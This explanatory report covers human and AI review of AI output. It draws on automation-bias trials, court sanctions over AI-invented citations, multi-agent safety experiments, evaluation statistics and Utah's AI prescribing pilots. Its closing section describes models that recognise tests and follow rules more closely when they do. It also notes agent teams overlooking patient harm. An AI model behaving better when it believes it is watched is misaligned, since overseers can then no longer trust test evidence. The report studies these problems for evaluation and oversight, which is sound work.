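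A reviewer who knows the tool's true error rate, and checks for the best length of time, lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts whether the tool gets 2% or 20% of them wrong. A more accurate tool therefore saves time but leaves just as many errors in the finished work, until its error rate falls below the threshold. This exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors.

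In this model, a reviewer who trusts the tool too much loses more time than they save. If the tool is wrong in at least 8.5% of drafts and the reviewer thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses far more to the extra errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. To be 95% confident that the error rate is low enough to stop checking, the reviewer would need to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error.

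### Do people check less when errors are rare?

The most direct evidence comes from a hiring experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In it, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, some with advice from an AI system whose quality varied at random. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They also put in less effort and spent less time on the résumés. Their loss of attention therefore outweighed the benefit of better advice.

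*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment with an older kind of automation, in which people detected more of the system's failures when it failed more often. Even then, they detected fewer than people who did the task by hand. Psychologists have also found that people searching an image are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Some of those misses are hasty responses that people can correct if they get a second chance.

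Interviews with users of AI agents suggest how people come to miss errors at work. One person in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined the agent's output at first but later stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others checked less because they were short of time or the task seemed unimportant. Some stayed involved throughout but checked only whether the agent had finished or whether the result seemed plausible. You could not tell from a log of a person's approvals how carefully they had checked each step.

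### Physicians given wrong advice on purpose

A trial in Pakistan measured how incorrect AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

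The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients. Three other physicians, who didn't know who was in which group, scored the reasoning.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

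The errors probably affected the altered cases more than these averages suggest. If the errors didn't affect the other three cases, the physicians got about 62% of the altered ones right instead of about 90%. They still got most of the altered cases right, so they didn't simply copy the advice. The Nigerian health workers, who did little better than chance when choosing among an LLM's suggestions, had less training.

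The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. The AI was also wrong much more often than a good system would be. That may have made the physicians more suspicious than they would be at work, where a wrong answer might follow fifty right ones.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group was also told how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmarks and shown a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other LLMs. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the two measures separately, but only the traffic light could have shown physicians which recommendations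 to doubt.

AI advice can still do much more good than harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. In 477 of them (9.1%), the pathologist had been wrong without the AI and was right with it. The reverse happened in 32 (0.6%). These counts don't show what share of the AI's errors the pathologists caught. If the model was seldom wrong, they had few chances to be misled.

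### Who files faulty briefs

Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 US cases from Charlotin's database, up to October 2025, in which a lawyer's filing contained errors known or suspected to have been caused by AI. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 90% were solo or small practices: 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers.

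Pfefferkorn attributes this to the heavy caseloads and limited support these lawyers often have. The figures fit that explanation but don't establish it, because nobody has counted how many AI-assisted filings come from firms of each size. The AI tool is known in only 34 of the cases. Lawyers used ChatGPT in 18 of these and Westlaw's tools in six, so some were using products made for legal research.

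### Lacey v. State Farm

Large firms have more people to check a brief, but each may assume that someone else has done it. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, two firms represented the plaintiff, and one of them, K&L Gates, has more than 1,000 lawyers. An order from the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025) describes what happened:

1. A lawyer at the other firm, Ellis George, used AI tools to write an outline for a brief and sent it to K&L Gates.
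2. The K&L Gates lawyers put the material into the brief. They didn't know that it came from AI, and they didn't ask.
3. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist.
4. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, couldn't find two of the authorities and emailed the lawyers.
5. They removed those two and filed the brief again the same day, with about six AI errors still in it.

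Wilner wrote that the false legal authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and had almost ended up in a judicial order. He threw out the briefs, refused the plaintiff's requests for documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

Adding a second reviewer can let more errors through if each reviewer relies on the other to check. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 80% of errors and misses 20%. Two equally skilled reviewers who check only half the time catch 40% each, so together they miss 36% ($0.6 \times 0.6$).

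### Errors in two judges' own rulings

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued rulings with AI errors. Julien Neals's ruling in New Jersey contained made-up quotations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025). MeriTalk reported that Henry Wingate's order in Mississippi misquoted a law, named parties who weren't in the case and referred to statements by four people who had nothing to do with it.

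Both judges explained themselves in letters after a senator asked about the rulings. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against a policy the judge had communicated only verbally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with a draft. In both offices, drafts normally went through several reviews and a citation-checking tool, but both judges said that staff had mistakenly published an early draft before these checks.

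Lawyers in both cases spotted the errors. In New Jersey, the defence wrote to the court about them 22 days after the ruling. Neals has since put the AI policy in writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, with a printout of each cited case attached.

### Fines, suspensions and the weight of candour

Penalties can give lawyers a stronger reason to check AI output, and courts have made them harsher. A federal court in Oregon ordered a lawyer to pay more than $100,000 in 2026, heise reported. Other courts have ended cases or stopped lawyers from practising. A New York judge ended a case as a sanction, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

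How lawyers respond after an error comes to light greatly affects whether they are punished. Wilner declined to punish the individual lawyers in *Lacey* because they had admitted fault fully and sincerely. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

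Lawyers who evade or mislead the court receive harsher penalties. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit suspended a lawyer for six months over a brief with hallucinations and false statements about using AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals then suspended him from the immigration courts as well, although he disputed that he had knowingly misled the court (Mullane, *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney*, 2026). In November, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, such as neglecting clients (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026).

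It is unclear whether any of this has reduced the errors. Charlotin's count of cases kept growing as penalties rose. The quarterly figures fell during 2026, but he mostly credits better tools for that. The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) says it doesn't systematically track such cases nationally, so there are no official figures to compare with his.

Court penalties may do little to make lawyers check AI-written briefs. If one unchecked brief in ten contains a false citation, and courts punish one in ten of those, a $5,000 fine adds an expected cost of only $50 per brief. Checking the brief probably costs more than that in lawyer's time. A suspension is a much harsher penalty, but a lawyer who believes the citations are real won't expect to be punished. Rewarding candour encourages lawyers to admit an error quickly, but does little to make them look for it before filing.

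### Agents that check agents

Using AI to check AI may not solve the problem of human inattention, because agents in a team can also leave problems for one another to handle. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams building the same software, using five models from Anthropic. One task was to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

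The agents had two goals that could not both be met: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the agents had to catch at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost $1,445 on average, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

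With all five models, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 35 for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 for the two weaker models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to build a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five.

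Srinivasan and colleagues had another LLM read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. The researchers call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help because others are present. The table compares other arrangements with the basic team on the sepsis job, averaged over the models.

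| Arrangement | Change in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | +13 points (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15 points |
| Team with one agent in charge of safety | +26 points |
| Team with both the specification and the safety lead | +32 points |
| Single agent | +24 points |

The single agent's 24-point advantage shrank to 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This supports their explanation, though the evidence is correlational. The explanation fitted the news job less well. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help on either job, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Unlike an ordinary reviewer, the safety lead was responsible for the whole program and was allowed to change any part of it.

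AI reviewers also check less when they expect fewer errors. Lijo had one model check briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. Using several models can help, but they still miss many errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reviews of different models found only 56.7% of the errors the researcher had planted.

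### Checks that do not depend on attention

A program that looks up every citation in a database of real cases works equally well whether invented cases are common or rare, unlike a reviewer who relaxes when errors are rare. If the program catches 95% of invented cases, a tool that invents 10% of its citations will have 0.5% of its citations invented and missed. For a tool that invents 2%, the figure is 0.1%. Inventing a fifth as many citations therefore still leaves a fifth as many missed errors.

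A citation checker catches only the errors it can look up. In *Lacey*, it would have found the non-existent cases, and a program that also searched the text of real decisions could have found the false quotations. A person would still have to read the cases to find any that were misdescribed. The check also has to be hard to skip, since both judges' offices already had a citation checker. A court could run one automatically on every document when it is filed, including the court's own rulings.

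Requiring lawyers to disclose AI use is less promising. Some US courts have introduced such rules, but a lawyer quoted by heise points out that AI is now built into ordinary office software, so nearly every document would need a label. Labels that common wouldn't help anyone decide which documents to check.

For errors that need human judgement, the reviewer should see the evidence rather than a persuasive summary of it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI answers against a document. Explanations written by an LLM made people rely on the answers more and spot fewer wrong ones. Showing relevant passages from the document was a better compromise for simple checks, but harder ones may require the whole document. Wingate's printouts also put the evidence in front of the reviewer, but they help only if the second clerk reads them.

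It also helps if the person reaches a view before seeing the AI's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60% would together miss 8% ($0.2 \times 0.4$) if their errors were mostly unrelated. Someone who starts from the AI's answer may repeat its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), when a model had got a question wrong, people who saw its output directly adopted the wrong answer more than half the time.

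An organisation can also plant known errors in the work its reviewers check, then tell them which ones they missed. In visual search experiments, people were less likely to miss rare targets when they were occasionally given test targets and feedback. The benefit was largely limited to the kind of target planted, so planting only invented cases would give reviewers poor practice at spotting real cases that are misdescribed. The organisation could also use the planted errors to estimate $s$, the share of errors its reviewers catch, which it would otherwise have to guess.

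## Tests that come closer to real use

Planted errors test the reviewers, but an organisation also needs to know how often the system itself will fail at the job. Several methods can give better evidence of this than an exam or a benchmark. The table lists them, starting with those furthest from real use.

| Method | Assumption it mainly checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs with varied inputs | A system that succeeds once will succeed again | Computing time |
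| Replaying past cases | The test's tasks and inputs resemble the work | Experts' time to settle the right answers |
| Silent trial | Live inputs resemble the test inputs | Connecting the system, then waiting for outcomes |
| Test with real users | Users get what testers get | Recruiting and paying people |
| Randomised trial in use | Better output leads to better outcomes | Often thousands of participants over many months |
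| Staged release | Remaining failures are mild, or someone catches them | Reviewers' time, and risk to the first users |

None of these methods determines how heavily to penalise each kind of error, so the testers still have to decide that.

### Repeated runs and replayed cases

To calculate pass^k, testers only have to run each task several times. Rabanser and colleagues go further and recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of each task instead of relying on a fixed set, which also makes it harder for an agent to find the answers online. They recommend repeating the tests after launch, because companies move databases and update tools. These tests are fairly cheap, but they cover only the changes that testers thought of, and the tasks may still differ from the organisation's own.

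A replay tests the system on real past cases instead. A company might give an agent last month's customer requests and compare its decisions with those of the staff. Testers have to hide everything that entered the record after each decision. Otherwise the system can use clues it wouldn't have in practice, as the first Epic sepsis model did with antibiotic orders. Testers also need to know which of the original decisions were right. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that spent months collecting and labelling cases because their fields had no public data.

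Replays work well for single decisions, such as whether to approve an invoice, but badly for conversations, because the agent may ask a question whose answer isn't in the record.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. Dutta and colleagues tested the second Epic sepsis model this way. The system has to handle late blood results, missing fields and network faults, which a cleaned-up historical file may not contain. Its predictions also can't influence patients' outcomes, because the staff don't see them.

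Before any nurse has to respond to an alert, a silent trial can show how much work a system would create. At the rates found in Michigan, a silent trial of the first Epic model in a hospital with 100 admissions a day would have shown about 18 alerts a day, 16 of them false.

The organisation pays to connect the system and gets no benefit until the trial ends. It should decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output points to an urgent danger. Warning the staff might protect a patient, but that case would no longer be a fair test.

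Silent trials can't show whether people will ignore good advice or accept bad advice. They are also harder to run with agents, because each action depends on the result of the one before. Testers can record the first command an agent proposes, but to see its tenth they need a copy of the system in which the first nine have taken effect. The copy must not contain working credentials for the live system, such as the token that the PocketOS agent found.

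### Tests with users and randomised trials

Testing a system with its intended users means measuring what they do after reading its output. In the Oxford trial, this measurement revealed a loss that exam questions and simulated patients had not predicted. A company can make the test more realistic by having staff use a tool on their current work while a colleague independently redoes a sample of it. But people who know they are in a study may check its output more carefully than they will six months later.

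A randomised trial in real use can show whether a system improves outcomes, because only chance determines who gets it. But even the Kenyan trial, with 9,691 patients, could not establish whether AI Consult reduced treatment failures.

Software companies run a cheaper kind of randomised trial called an A/B test, in which each user gets one of two versions at random. These tests can include thousands of people within days, but they often measure an outcome that shows up quickly, such as whether a customer contacts the company again. An AI agent that wrongly convinced customers they had no right to a refund might do very well on that measure.

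### What a run without failures can show

All these methods need a great many cases to provide much evidence about rare failures. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find an upper limit with 95% confidence, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

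$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The true rate may be far below the limit. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

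Some reliability targets are too strict to confirm by testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming it with the $3/n$ rule would require a single aircraft to fly for about 340,000 years without such an error. Engineers therefore also have to rely on design, such as backup systems that keep one fault from causing a crash.

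The limit also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a system handles 30,000 requests from adults without a serious failure, and the clinic then opens it to children. If children make up 5% of the requests and the system fails on 1 in 100 of those, the overall failure rate is at least 1 in 2,000. That is five times the limit, and testing more adults would not have revealed the problem.

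Repeating the same tasks can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If testers run 300 tasks 100 times each, they get 30,000 results but have still tried only 300 tasks. If every run succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the system always fails on no more than about 1% of such tasks. Counting the 30,000 results as separate tasks would wrongly lower that limit to 0.01%.

Reviewers also have to notice the failures. If they notice a share $d$ of them, the limit becomes $3/(nd)$. If they miss half, 30,000 apparently clean trials give the same limit as 15,000 trials in which reviewers would catch every failure.

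### How teams test and limit agents in practice

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed the developers of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built their own test sets, most of them from material such as logs and support tickets.

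Of the 31 developers who answered the question about evaluation, 74% said their systems rely on human evaluation, though they could name several methods. Some teams had an LLM grade the output, then sent experts the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is important because an LLM can give a wrong answer a high score.

Feedback can be slow. A programming agent's code either passes its tests or doesn't, but a team whose agent handled insurance approvals learned of errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

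Many teams limited the harm from failures instead of trying to prove that failures were rare. In the survey, 68% of the agents took no more than about ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. Short runs also give small errors less chance to add up. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete ten in a row about 90% of the time. One team's agent could investigate faults in a live system but not change anything, so it wrote reports for engineers. Other agents worked in an isolated copy, and their changes had to pass automatic checks before going live. About half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, who could spot errors before customers were affected.

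The study relied on what developers reported. It covered only systems in use or in pilots, so it can't show whether abandoned projects had used the same safeguards. Models can now work unaided for much longer, so the ten-step figure may be out of date.

### Utah's acne pilot as a staged release

A staged release adds users and reduces supervision as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system chooses from a set of preapproved treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne.

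The pilot has three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews them afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample.

Accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's blog, says two physicians approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, and that the later sample is 10% each month. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients. ABC News reports that Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state to move to the next stage.

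If physicians find no serious prescribing error in the first 100 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 3%. After 500 cases without one, the limit is 0.6%. At that rate, the app would make 120 serious errors if it treated 20,000 people.

A lack of harm to patients is weaker evidence than a lack of errors. In the first stage, physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before anyone uses it, so only the next 400 patients show what happens when the system prescribes by itself. If none of them is seriously harmed, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.75%, or about 1 in 130.

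With so few patients, a system could also meet the 95% target by chance. A system whose true agreement rate is 93% would have about a 29% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand and that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations in real cases. If 10,000 cases had produced no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be 0.03%, but Nolla's figures don't show how many serious errors there were.

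The result can depend on how the company counts agreement. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. After a second physician reviewed the cases that the first had questioned, at least one physician had approved 97%. The system would therefore meet a 95% target only if the second review counted. Utah set higher targets for another company, Legion, which renews psychiatric drugs. Legion's system must reach over 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

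Agreement is also a proxy. Physicians who see the system's recommendation may tend to accept it, and they may have no more information about the patient than the system had. Their agreement can't show whether the treatment works. Topical acne treatments often take two or three months to reach their full effect, but the first stage may last only four weeks and the second only eight. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients could provide better evidence if someone outside the company analyses them.

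In the third stage, reviewers will miss most errors that patients don't report. If 1,000 prescriptions a month included three serious errors, a 10% sample would contain at least one in only 27% of months ($1-0.9^3$). Nolla says a physician will also review every case with a side effect or an escalation. That should catch a bad reaction to a cream, but not a skin cancer that both the patient and the system took for acne.

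Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The objection is reasonable, but reviewers might catch more by carefully checking a sample that includes some planted errors than by looking quickly at everything.

It also matters who does the checking. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is one of the physicians overseeing its pilot. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah has brought in outside evaluators for its health pilots. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla share anonymised patient data with approved auditors, states that the pilot isn't a state endorsement, and bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm.

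A staged release can keep a system in an early phase while evidence is limited. Doctronic's release was still in its first phase after seven months. At about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

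Acne is a sensible place to start because most errors should be mild, so a failure rate of 0.6% is easier to accept than it would be for heart drugs. But Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and sees promise in using AI to treat urinary infections and flu. Five hundred adult acne cases without an error would be little evidence of how well AI would treat teenagers or those other illnesses.

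### When the model changes before the trial ends

The Utah pilot lasts a year, long enough for several new models to come out. Strictly, the count of clean cases starts again with each new model. If Nolla changed models after 300 of its 500 patients, the limits would be 1% for the old model and 1.5% for the new one, instead of 0.6%.

A trial of an old model still provides useful information about people and places, such as how often the Kenyan clinical officers ignored valid alerts. The Kenyan trial also measured how often treatment fails without AI, which planners of the next trial need to know to decide how many patients to enrol.

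Testers can also use the old model's results to check its replacement with less expert review. Suppose experts have reviewed 1,000 of the old model's answers and found 40 errors. The new model gives equivalent answers in 940 cases, so the experts review only the other 60. If the new model corrects 25 of the old errors and introduces 10 new ones, it makes 25 errors in total. This comparison could miss changes in how users react, for example if the new model's wrong answers are more convincing.

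Even if the new model has better benchmark scores, skipping the comparison would be risky. Pan and colleagues found that newer models could break working agents, and one team kept old models running alongside the new ones for this reason. A company can also introduce the new model in stages, starting with a random share of requests, and keep the old one available in case results get worse.

### Models that recognise tests

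Some leading models can distinguish tests from real use much more often than chance. Some note in their written reasoning that a task looks like a test, and some follow rules more closely when they do. Possible clues include invented company names, unusually complete instructions and a contrived opportunity to break a rule.

This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of knowledge, because a model can't supply a diagnosis it doesn't know just because it is being tested. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and never deletes data without permission in those. Of 30,000 clean trials, only 6,000 would be evidence about real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Since nobody knows the true share, testers can't simply correct for it. Tests could also overstate the risk, if a model takes more risks because it has worked out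 that the data is fake.

Replaying real cases removes some of the clues that a system is being tested, but old dates or an email tool that never gets a reply may still reveal the test. A silent trial leaves fewer clues because the system receives the same inputs as it would in use. An agent that has to be tested in an isolated copy of the live software may still detect that it is in a copy, so its developers also have to monitor it after release.
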